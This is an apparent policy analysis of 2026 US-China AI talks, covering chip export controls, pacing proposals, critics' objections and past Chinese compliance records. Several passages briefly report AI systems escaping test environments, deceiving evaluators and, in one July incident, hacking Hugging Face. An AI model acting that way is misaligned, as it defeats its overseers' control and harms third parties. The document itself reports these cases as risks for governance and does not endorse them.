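China has strong reasons to refuse a limit that would freeze it in second place. Chhabra (2025), testifying before the US Senate, took Xi's remarks to the party's Politburo in April 2025 as a sign that the party knows where it is behind and is mobilizing to catch up. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for pacing frontier AI development and cooperating with China, but also for continued restrictions on the chips China can buy. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the essay as "fearmongering", and *Global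 Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" (WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). *China Daily*, the party's English-language newspaper, said one of the essay's aims was "to blunt China's AI advance" (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

These were replies to a company's proposal for an unattractive version of pacing. Amodei was asking China to slow down alongside the United States, which was ahead and would go on denying it chips. The replies show that Beijing dislikes those terms, but not whether it would refuse a limit that let it partly catch up or that constrained the United States more. *China Daily* said that the two countries should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone. Trump has claimed that China shares his wish to leave AI where it is, and Bessent has said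 that China would not pause, but neither is a reliable source on the least China would accept in a deal.

China's attachment to open-weight models is a problem for the aim the two governments most clearly share, which is keeping powerful AI away from criminals and terrorists. Chinese companies release some of the most powerful downloadable models in the world, and Xi made openness a main theme of his July speech. Cai thinks American pressure on Chinese models could backfire by turning a race to catch up with closed American models into a contest between global ecosystems, where cheap open models give China an advantage. She has also said that AI security should not become an excuse to restrict open-source models.

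Beijing would lose little by promising to keep dangerous models from non-state actors if the promise covered only stolen or misused closed models. If it also covered open releases, China would have to give up part of its commercial strategy. That may be negotiable. The Center for American Progress notes that some experts took Xi's remarks on safety to mean that he might restrict open releases if they created security problems. Washington has also hesitated to restrict open models. After American technology companies objected, the administration took no action against Chinese open-weight models and exempted them from its testing framework. Both governments would have to change course to agree on a rule for when a model is too dangerous to release openly.

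Beijing also wants a larger role in writing global AI rules. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization that could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to the Greek news site Liberal. China launched it in Shanghai in July 2026. Xiao writes that some American policymakers see it as a response to Pax Silica, Washington's grouping of countries on AI supply chains. Trump opposes global regulation, so the United States probably won't support such a body if it has real powers. But Beijing has not made American membership a condition of the bilateral talks, so the two governments can set this disagreement aside.

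### Do Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI?

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. If Chinese leaders consider this a real danger, going without an agreement is worse for them than it looks, and there are more deals that both sides could accept. Xi's repeated demand for human control is some evidence that they do. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's words in September reflected growing concern in China over whether either government could contain the technology. China's standards administration, working with the country's internet regulator, also says that officials must monitor AI because it may go beyond human control.

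Chinese scholars discuss the danger of losing control of AI in much the same terms as Western ones. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations warned in May that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. In the Tsinghua collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao lists loss of control over advanced systems among the risks that neither country can manage alone. Cai wants the two governments to compare their tests for whether AI agents, which act with little supervision, depart from human objectives.

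Some Chinese developers are doing practical work on the problem. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark thought its results were similar to his company's. Xiao says the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to speak publicly about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and evaluating its safety.

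There are also reasons to think that Beijing means something narrower. The phrase "human control" suits a party that wants to control what AI says as well as what it does. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many ways. In the most direct reporting on what Chinese officials fear, people familiar with their thinking said in August that the officials worried that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon, and asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for ordinary purposes (The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). A government with that fear wants access to the model or protection from it, and may have little interest in slowing its own labs.

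The scholars are also an imperfect guide to the leadership's views. Many take part in Track 2 dialogues and have an interest in presenting China as a willing partner. They also disagree about the technology. Lu Chuanying, who wrote the Tsinghua collection's chapter on artificial general intelligence, stresses that its technical route, timing and effects are still uncertain. There is even less evidence of what the leadership thinks about superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Xi's remarks concern AI as a whole, and none of those quoted here mentions a system that surpasses human beings.

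This evidence suggests that Chinese leaders see loss of control of AI as one of several risks the state has to manage, but it does not suggest they think the danger is near enough to justify slower development. The clearest sign of a change would be Beijing delaying or restricting a leading Chinese model because of this risk, despite the commercial cost.

The same doubt applies to Washington. Trump called fears about AI a hoax in September and dismissed calls to slow development as a "SICK conspiracy". Negotiators waiting for Beijing to share the alarm of American safety researchers cannot assume that Trump shares it. In the worked example above, a deal was still possible when only one country thought the race dangerous, but it may not be possible when neither does.

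### Chip access for safety commitments

The most commonly suggested trade is for the United States to relax its export controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Each government would get something it has asked for and the other can provide. Chinese officials have raised chips in AI talks from the beginning. At Geneva in 2024 they took a "stern stance" on American restrictions, according to a foreign ministry statement reported in PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The statement supports Singer's account of what the Chinese delegation wanted. The Fudan researchers call chips the most easily verified test of whether both sides are sincere about the dialogue.

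Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute has explained why Beijing finds it hard to leave chip controls out of the talks. If the United States wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while limiting its access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A Chinese official might fear that safety rules will restrict what China is allowed to build, adding to the limits that chip controls place on its ability to build advanced AI.

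Singer thinks Washington should reject "chips for safety" in 2026, as it did in 2024. He does not argue the point at length, but the rest of his case suggests a reason. He believes both countries now recognize the most extreme risks and would benefit from managing them. If so, the United States would be making a concession to get China to do something it should want to do anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want to keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. They prefer a modest exchange of technical practices to anything like an arms control negotiation.

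American officials reject the trade mainly because they see chips as the source of their lead. This is a strong objection because, as the worked example showed, selling an advanced chip cannot widen the zone if it helps China's chances of winning as much as it hurts America's. The sale could still serve as a side payment, but only if the safety China offered in return were worth more to the United States than the lead it gave up. Timing is also a problem, because China could keep the chips once it had them but would have to honor its safety promises year after year.

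These objections are weaker for chips that China would mostly use to run products for customers, because such chips might benefit Chinese companies more than they would harm US security. The H200 looked like a test of this idea. In May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, of up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. By late May, Nvidia had delivered none, and in November Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders".

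Trump and Bessent say that China is holding back because it wants to develop its own chips. The Fudan researchers agree in part. Chinese chips made up more than 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, and Beijing does not want its computing infrastructure to depend on suppliers that Washington can cut off. But the researchers blame American conditions more. Rules issued in January 2026 require sellers to give part of their revenue to the US government and to send the chips through the United States for testing, which makes Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden access. Beijing raised similar fears in 2025 about the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, and discouraged companies from using it.

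The unbought H200s show that Beijing puts a low value on second-tier chips sold on American terms, but they aren't evidence that it puts a low value on compute. Chinese companies had been renting far better hardware in data centres abroad, a loophole that experts told the Associated Press had given China access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced chips (WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026)). A company that could rent those chips in Malaysia had less reason to buy H200s from a supplier it distrusted.

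The rule of 16 November was meant to close that loophole. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempts companies headquartered in the United States, and restricts remote access by Chinese companies. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits, telling reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there".

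If the rule works, it will leave China worse off without an agreement, because Chinese labs will have less compute. It may also make the H200 more attractive. An increase in Chinese orders over the next few months would suggest that companies had been renting instead of buying. If orders stay low, Beijing's wish for self-reliance and its objections to the American conditions better explain the weak demand. Beijing may also deny that it has lost much ground. Cai regards the July release of Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as proof that years of chip controls have failed to keep Chinese models away from the frontier.

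The rule also gives Washington something new to trade. The United States could restore some access to rented chips in return for safety commitments and cut it off if China broke them, which would be easier than taking back chips already sold. This would ease the American worry about making concessions before China meets its commitments. Beijing would dislike the arrangement because its labs would depend on a service that Washington could end at any time. The Fudan researchers expect China to reject "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access, and this access would be even more conditional. No official in either government appears to have proposed such a trade.

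For now, neither side makes safety talks depend on chips. Xiao had advised both governments against new restrictions just before a dialogue, but the United States introduced one three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi still attended and called for coordination on AI safety. Greer had kept advanced chips out of the September talks, which still produced the incident channel. Modest safety agreements therefore seem possible without a concession on chips, though Beijing may well ask for one before it accepts a limit on what its labs can build.

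### Where the stated positions overlap

| Issue | United States | China | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of military decisions | Humans should take part in all major decisions | AI should always stay under human control | Yes in principle, with details unsettled |
| Warnings about AI incidents | Proposed a notification system | Agreed to a channel | Yes |
| Testing of advanced models | Wants to exchange methods before release | Open to exchanges, but not to standards set by Washington | Partly |
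| Misuse by non-state actors | A leading aim of the talks | Wants joint action against misuse | Yes for closed models, unclear for open ones |
| Open-weight models | Worried about Chinese models, but has not banned them | Central to its AI strategy | Little |
| Slower frontier development | Rejects calls to slow down | Rejects proposals that would preserve the American lead | None so far |
| Advanced chips | Will sell older ones under licence | Wants fair access without American conditions | Little |
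| Global rules | Opposes "globalist" regulation | Wants a UN-centred system and its own new organization | None |

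## The argument that talks are futile or harmful

Many people in Washington think the two governments' positions overlap too little to make negotiating worthwhile, or that a negotiation would leave the United States worse off. Some would rather not talk, others would talk but sign nothing binding, and others would sign agreements only on narrow subjects.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, came close to opposing talks outright. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, he told the news site Semafor that he saw no path to a useful channel for now, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Gordon Chang of the Gatestone Institute and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, two American think tanks, raised similarly strong objections on Fox News soon after the Woodside meeting in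 2023. Chang expected an unenforceable agreement under which the United States would give up AI's advantages in aiming conventional weapons. Picarsic thought Washington had no leverage over China and could not police what happened inside the Chinese market. Both men objected to agreements rather than to talks themselves, but there is little reason to hold talks if no agreement is ever worth signing.

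The best-known argument for holding talks without signing an agreement is R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*. The free-market Washington think tank welcomes a dialogue and wants crisis channels, but warns that talks between great powers can drift into binding limits that hold back only the side that honors them. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as examples. Some supporters of diplomacy would also start with talks alone. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* proposes exchanging information about risks with no expectation, at this stage, of reaching any agreement.

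Talking is harder to separate from signing than R Street's advice implies. A crisis channel is itself an agreement, and it works only if both governments have settled which incidents to report. R Street also hopes for a consensus on military AI. Its real objection is to any enforceable limit on American development, whether or not anyone signs a document.

Narrow agreements have broader support. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* argued in 2024 that the subject was too large for a single treaty and recommended several bargains, each aimed at a specific risk. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, would begin with a working group on one or two subjects, such as the use of AI to build chemical or biological weapons. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that he backed the administration's dialogue and wanted it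 to lead to "some kind of international agreement". Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to see the details.

Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, want more than any of these. In September they asked Trump to seek a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced models, and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*. The text in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* also calls for technical ways to verify any agreement.

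### The five premises

No single critic sets out the whole case against talks, but their objections fit together into an argument with five premises:

1. China will not accept any limit that matters.
2. If China did accept one, it would break it.
3. The United States would not detect the cheating in time.
4. Even if both countries complied, the leader would give up more than the follower.
5. Talking does harm even when it leads nowhere.

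If the first four premises are true, talks about limits would fail. But the United States may lose very little by holding talks that fail, so only the claim that talking does harm supports refusing to hold them.

Even a small harm from talks could outweigh their expected benefit. In the worked example above, a deal left the two countries with 85 to share instead of 80, on a scale where winning the race is worth 100. If they split the gain evenly, the deal is worth 2.5 to the United States. Talks with a one-in-ten chance of producing it are then worth 0.25, so a critic who can show that talks would do slightly more harm than that has a good argument against holding them. A supporter can answer that talks may also produce smaller agreements, which are more likely.

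The claim that China would refuse a limit is also in tension with the claim that it would cheat on one. A government that expected to cheat without being caught would have little reason to refuse, because signing would slow its rival but not itself. If Beijing bargains hard over a limit, it probably expects the limit to constrain it. Critics can reply that Beijing would accept only limits the United States could not verify. This position is more careful, but it depends heavily on how well monitoring works.

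Cheating is also a bigger problem for some agreements than for others. A government could gain a lot by secretly exceeding a cap on training runs, but much less by failing to report an accident. If China did not report one, the United States would know about as much as it would have without a reporting channel, unless it had come to rely on the channel.

### Would China accept a limit that matters?

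There is good evidence that China would refuse limits on the pace of AI development. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones and believe that runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, is still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, so they have little reason to accept a slowdown. Chinese companies are also trying to speed up to close the gap with American models. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib support a deal on pacing in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), but say that China will reject one that leaves it permanently in second place.

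Senior Chinese AI figures said much the same at a forum in Hong Kong, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, published in December. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace.

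Yet Gao also said he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are among the systems that most worry American safety researchers. The restriction might soon matter, because the panel reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with self-improving AI, though a skeptic could say that banning such systems concedes little until someone can build one. Gao advises the government but does not negotiate for it, so his remarks suggest that the restriction is worth proposing but do not show that Beijing would accept it.

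Beijing already places some limits on its own companies. Chan notes that developers must register most new public-facing models and pass tests before release. In September a Chinese standards committee published a framework that lists self-improvement, deception of evaluators and escape from test environments as risks, and recommends that developers check safety during training. The framework is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, and Chinese law doesn't give independent evaluators an ongoing role inside labs. China's binding rules were written mainly to control content. They show that the state can restrain its developers, which matters for any deal, but they don't show that it wants to do so for the reasons Americans have in mind.

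The official view of the danger may be changing. Premier Li Qiang warned in June of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reported that China's spy chief said in September that AI could endanger the party's rule. Chan reports that a senior internet regulator has spoken of "extreme loss of control" and cited American models that broke out of their test environments. None of these officials proposed slowing Chinese labs. Premise 1 therefore holds fairly well for a general slowdown, but poorly for limits on particular dangers.

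### Bessent's claim that China will not pause

Bessent made the most influential statement of this premise on 8 September 2026, at an event held by Breitbart News, a right-wing American outlet. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." The wording of the quote differs slightly between the Center for American Progress and NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He also said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. House Speaker Mike Johnson used the same reasoning five days later to rule out a moratorium, the Los Angeles Times reported.

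Bessent's remark could mean that China would refuse to stop if the United States stopped by itself, or that China would refuse even if the United States offered to stop too, with inspections. The first claim is very likely true but has little bearing on whether a deal is possible. Only the second would make talks about a pause pointless, and Bessent offered no evidence for it. The Center for American Progress points out that his reasoning assumed Chinese non-cooperation, so he might change his mind if China became willing to cooperate, though it acknowledges that he might not.

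Neither government appears to have tested the belief by offering the other a mutual pause. American officials went to New York with proposals for notification and self-policing, which did not require anyone to stop. Amodei's call for pacing was only a company's proposal, and he told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down, Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. The Democratic senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause but did not offer one to Xi.

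A private offer would be a useful test of Bessent's claim if it specified which training runs would stop, for how long, and what each side could inspect. Beijing's agreement in principle would prove little, since it would require no concession. Agreement to a first step that did require one, such as letting outsiders see how a lab uses its chips, would be better evidence. One refusal might only be bargaining, but several would support Bessent's claim much better than anything now on the public record.

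His belief could also be partly self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, suspicion alone can start a race. If Washington expects China to race, it speeds up. Beijing sees this and speeds up too, and each side appears to have been right about the other. Many Chinese commentators hold the matching belief about the United States. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes experts who think Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI are trying to contain China.

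Good monitoring can make this trap easier to escape. In Gan's model of a monitored pause, both countries go back to racing once one catches the other cheating. If inspectors catch 40 percent of violations, a government should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 57 percent chance that its rival will too. If they catch 80 percent, a 7 percent chance is enough. These figures have the same limits as Gan's own, but they suggest that a government that deeply distrusts its rival can still rationally agree to a pause if it expects to detect cheating quickly.

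None of this helps if either government would truly rather race than join a pause. Bessent's belief would then be correct for reasons diplomacy cannot change. Chan's account of Chinese thinking suggests that Beijing may take this view today, at least of a broad slowdown, and Trump's remarks suggest the same of Washington.

The other half of Bessent's claim, that Americans cannot slow down unless China does, is too strong. The Free Press Journal reported that Amodei and Altman both say their companies have slowed internal development in recent months, and that Altman says this put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. These slowdowns were partial and limited to leading companies, and no outsider has measured them. But they suggest that the leaders have some room to slow down even if China does not.

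Bessent himself did not treat the remark as a reason to avoid talks, and he opened the dialogue in New York twelve days later. In November he defended the dialogue but said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Does the leader give up more?

Restraint might hurt the leading country more than the one behind. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, and the two countries agree to a one-year freeze during which nobody trains a model stronger than the best American one. American labs would stop advancing at once, while Chinese labs would keep improving for eight months until they reached the ceiling, so the American lead would be gone by the time the freeze ended. Chang made a general version of this objection in 2023, arguing that China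 would use a deal to catch up while the United States, already ahead, would get little in return.

Different terms would protect the lead. A three-month freeze would leave five of the eight months. If both countries instead halved their speed, China would stay just as far behind in capability and would need sixteen months, rather than eight, to reach the current American level. But those terms would keep China in second place, which Chinese commentators say they will not accept. The strongest argument that no pacing deal could satisfy both governments is that Beijing rejects terms that preserve the American lead, while Washington rejects terms that erode it.

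A deal is still possible if the United States values the added safety more than the months it gives up, or if China accepts second place for a while in return for something else. Goldstein and Salib instead propose that Washington threaten to throttle China if it refuses to join a mutual deal. The threat would make refusal worse for China, but it would also confirm Beijing's suspicion that safety proposals are a form of containment. China might respond by working harder to secure supplies that Washington cannot cut off.

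How much the lost months matter depends on how valuable a lead is. According to the Los Angeles Times, many in the industry believe that the first company to master self-improving AI will advance so fast that no rival can catch up. If so, even a few months could decide the race, and whoever is ahead would give up a great deal by holding back. But self-improvement is also the process most likely to escape human control, so the danger grows with the potential gain. A government that considers only the gain will overestimate what it gives up by waiting.

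A lead can also make restraint easier, because the leader can spend time on safety without falling behind. Roussel and colleagues found that a race is most likely when rivals are nearly equal. Followers may also depend on the leader. In September, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models. If much of Chinese progress comes from such copying, an American pause would slow Chinese labs too, since they would have no newer models to copy. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of that progress comes from copying.

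The lost lead is therefore less of an obstacle when the gap is very small or very large. If the two countries are nearly level, a mutual cap sets both back about equally. If the United States is far ahead, it can pause briefly and still be ahead. Losing part of the lead matters most when the lead is only just decisive, so that eight months would win the race and five would not. American officials who oppose a pause have not said why they think the United States is in that position.

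The objection also does not apply to agreements that leave the pace of development alone. Bessent said in November that the understanding on human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported. Warning China about an escaped AI agent would not reduce the United States' lead, and American labs may be the more likely source of such an accident because they work with the strongest systems.

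### The costs of talking

Kimmel reports that hawks worry about delay. In some areas China wants to preserve the status quo, and drawn-out negotiations give the United States a reason not to act. Trump's reported delay of the tougher chip limits fits this worry, though the new rule still came out before he met Xi in Shenzhen. Talks could also delay regulation at home if Congress waited for an international agreement. The Democratic senators wrote that diplomacy should not hold up stronger American safeguards. The risk is real, but Washington can manage it as long as it never agrees to freeze its own policies in exchange for a meeting.

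The harm that critics mention most is leaked know-how. Blumenthal expects theft, while Chang expects companies to take a deal as a sign that it is safe to work with China, which would lead technology to flow there from the United States. Neither man pointed to a case in which China had obtained AI technology through an official dialogue. The extraction that American agencies complained about in September had been going on since at least late 2024, through ordinary requests to the models. For most of that time, the two governments were not holding AI talks.

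Technical exchanges would still need care. A detailed test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon might teach the other side which abilities to look for, and a full account of a cyberattack might reveal a weakness that others could exploit. Negotiators can reduce these risks by sharing results and general methods but withholding code, model parameters and details of unpatched flaws. Companies can also refuse access to their models. Semafor cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic declined to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos.

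Critics also fear that talks make Beijing look respectable. Kimmel accepts that China may want a dialogue partly to appear a "responsible power", and *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* similarly notes that both governments want the rest of the world to see them talking. But refusing to talk would not obviously deny Beijing this benefit. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, has called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*), so if Washington stayed away, Chinese diplomats could blame it for the lack of cooperation. There is little evidence on how much either course changes other countries' opinions.

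R Street is most concerned about pressure to produce a result that leaders can announce at a summit. It thinks the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI. It fears that finance officials will agree to frameworks and measurements that sound impressive but cannot work, because AI has no measure equivalent to a battleship's tonnage. Kimmel, who supports talks, agrees that governments sometimes want an agreement mainly to add to a list of results.

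The meetings of 2026 support half of this concern. Leaders have made quick, imprecise announcements but have shown no sign of drifting towards binding limits. The Free Press Journal describes the status of even the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. The results so far have been too weak to constrain anyone. This wastes effort and may create false confidence, but it does not take away the United States' lead. Adding engineers to both delegations would address R Street's complaint about expertise better than avoiding agreements would.

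### What talks could gain

The best case for talks does not depend on trusting China. The Center for American Progress argues that each government only has to recognize how badly it could suffer if AI escaped control, and that not testing the opening would be more foolish than trying and failing. It quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks the United States could influence China just by honestly sharing what it has observed. Her example is the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A technical briefing on such an incident is more persuasive than a warning, because Chinese experts could question the evidence.

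Better evidence about the risk could make a deal much easier to reach. In the worked example, the zone of possible agreement was ten times wider when China shared the American estimate of the risk than when it thought a deal would make nobody safer. If Chan is right that Chinese officials think runaway AI is far off, talks that changed their minds could make agreements possible that they would refuse today.

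The same briefing could backfire. Proof that American models are far ahead might persuade Beijing to race harder, and Chinese officials already worry about Mythos as a weapon. A briefing that shows a model is dangerous also shows how capable it is, and nobody knows which would impress Chinese leaders more. This risk is a better reason for caution than the fear that a conversation will turn into a treaty, but it applies to what American officials disclose rather than to whether they should meet.

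### Other reasons people dismiss talks

Domestic politics is one explanation for the dismissal of talks, though it has no bearing on whether the dismissal is justified. The threat of a Chinese victory is useful to officials who want to build faster, whatever they privately think of diplomacy. Bessent made his remark about a pause to a right-wing audience while the administration was fighting local opposition to data centres, and The Straits Times thought his comments that day were aimed at those opponents. Trump has said that China is the only country pleased by the backlash against AI.

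Party loyalty explains less. The senators who spoke to Semafor in May did not divide along party lines: the most skeptical was a Democrat and the most supportive a Republican. By September the demand for a formal agreement came from Democrats, but their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, was pressing Trump for tighter chip controls instead. Mark Beall made a conservative case for a deal in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* after meeting party advisers and lab directors in Beijing.

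The evidence on industry interest is limited and mixed. Companies building data centres benefit from the argument that America cannot slow down. But the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all called for pacing in September, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the labs of wanting to form a cartel and escape liability for cyberattacks. Picarsic instead suspected that American companies would trade away whatever leverage they had for access to Chinese customers. Commercial motives could therefore lead a company to support talks or oppose them. None of these accusations includes proof that lobbying changed the government's position on diplomacy.

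People also tend to value a proposal less when a rival makes it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. Chang wrote that whatever China wants is almost certainly not in America's interest. On the Chinese side, *China Daily* called the American appeals for a slowdown "self-serving" on the same day that a Chinese standards body warned about the same kind of runaway self-improvement, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The bias may not fully explain that reaction, because Amodei had combined his appeal with a call for tighter curbs on China. When Beall told a Chinese counterpart how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". These are anecdotes, and measuring the bias would require showing officials the same AI proposal attributed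 to different sources.

Former negotiators have seen many dialogues collapse. China suspended several after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and its military did not take the American defence secretary's call during the spy balloon crisis of 2023. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in Track 2 dialogues or AI safety, to rate twelve possible subjects for AI talks. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful on nearly every subject.

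Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, so the former officials thought talks were worth having but doubted they would work. With only thirteen people, drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, the sample is too small to settle much. The groups differ in both their knowledge of AI and their experience of China, and either difference could explain why the former officials were more pessimistic. Past failures are still fair evidence about whether talks would succeed, unlike partisanship or commercial interest, but most of these officials' experience comes from issues that Beijing did not see as threatening its survival.

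## Mistrust and the record of past promises

Critics who expect China to break any limit it accepts usually cite past promises they say it broke. Chinese officials can respond by citing promises they say the United States broke. Comparing the two records fairly requires a narrower definition of trust than the everyday one.

Trust here means one government's estimate of how likely another is to keep its word when it would benefit from breaking it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust similarly, as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", according to E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* Trust is a matter of degree, so a government can ask how much a particular deal requires.

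Trust differs from goodwill, since a friendly government may cheat if it thinks its survival is at stake, and an unfriendly one may still keep its promises. Trust matters less when neither side would gain by breaking an agreement. Good monitoring can bring an agreement closer to that point, as it did in Gan's model of a pause.

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, once said that the real question about an adversary was whether some agreement could leave both sides better off, not whether to trust him. That is the right test for whether a zone of possible agreement exists, but a deal both sides prefer can still fail if one expects the other to cheat. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends assessing both a government's reputation and its interest in keeping an agreement.

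### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its companies compete. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage against governments and armies.

The best data from before and after China's promise come from FireEye, an American security company that tracked 72 hacking groups it linked to China. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. In June 2016 American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Fortune's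 *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016).

Much of the decline came before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused all of it. FireEye points to pressures that had been building since 2013, including Xi's drive to bring military hackers under central control and the public exposure of their work. The US also charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014, and shortly before Xi's 2015 visit the press reported that it was preparing sanctions.

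FireEye's figures are also an imperfect measure of whether the promise was kept. The company could count break-ins, but it often could not tell whether files on navigation software, for example, were meant for an army or a business. Thirteen groups continued to break into corporate networks after the pledge, although in several cases FireEye saw no data leave. Some hackers may have become harder to detect.

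Whatever restraint China showed did not last. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on "intent", which neither government trusts the other to judge. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers, and officials said their campaign had violated the pledge. By then the United States had put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, so Beijing had less to lose by resuming the hacking. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the threat of punishment did more to restrain China than the promise did.

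### Unanswered calls and suspended talks

In February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the Defense Telephone Link. Wei declined the call, and his ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

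The refusal alarmed American officials, but it did not break a promise. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) contains the procedures for crisis calls that the two militaries agreed on that year. Notification is voluntary. The side that receives a request should reply within 24 hours, "positively or negatively", so either side may refuse a call even in a crisis.

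China had avoided such calls before. According to War on the Rocks, President Jiang Zemin would not take Bill Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. David Sedney, who negotiated the telephone link for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. He said that when Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened.

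RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, gives three reasons for this reluctance. Officials in a centralized system have little freedom to speak for their government. Chinese leaders may also think that talking would condone American military operations near their coast. And Chinese military writers treat a crisis as something to exploit for political ends, so answering quickly can look like giving in. All three reasons would apply to an accident involving AI, at least if Beijing blamed Washington for it.

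Talks in calmer times have held up better, though some political disputes have still interrupted them. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between theatre commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings under a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip*. It also suspended contacts on law enforcement and climate change. The two militaries restored high-level contact in December 2023, after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

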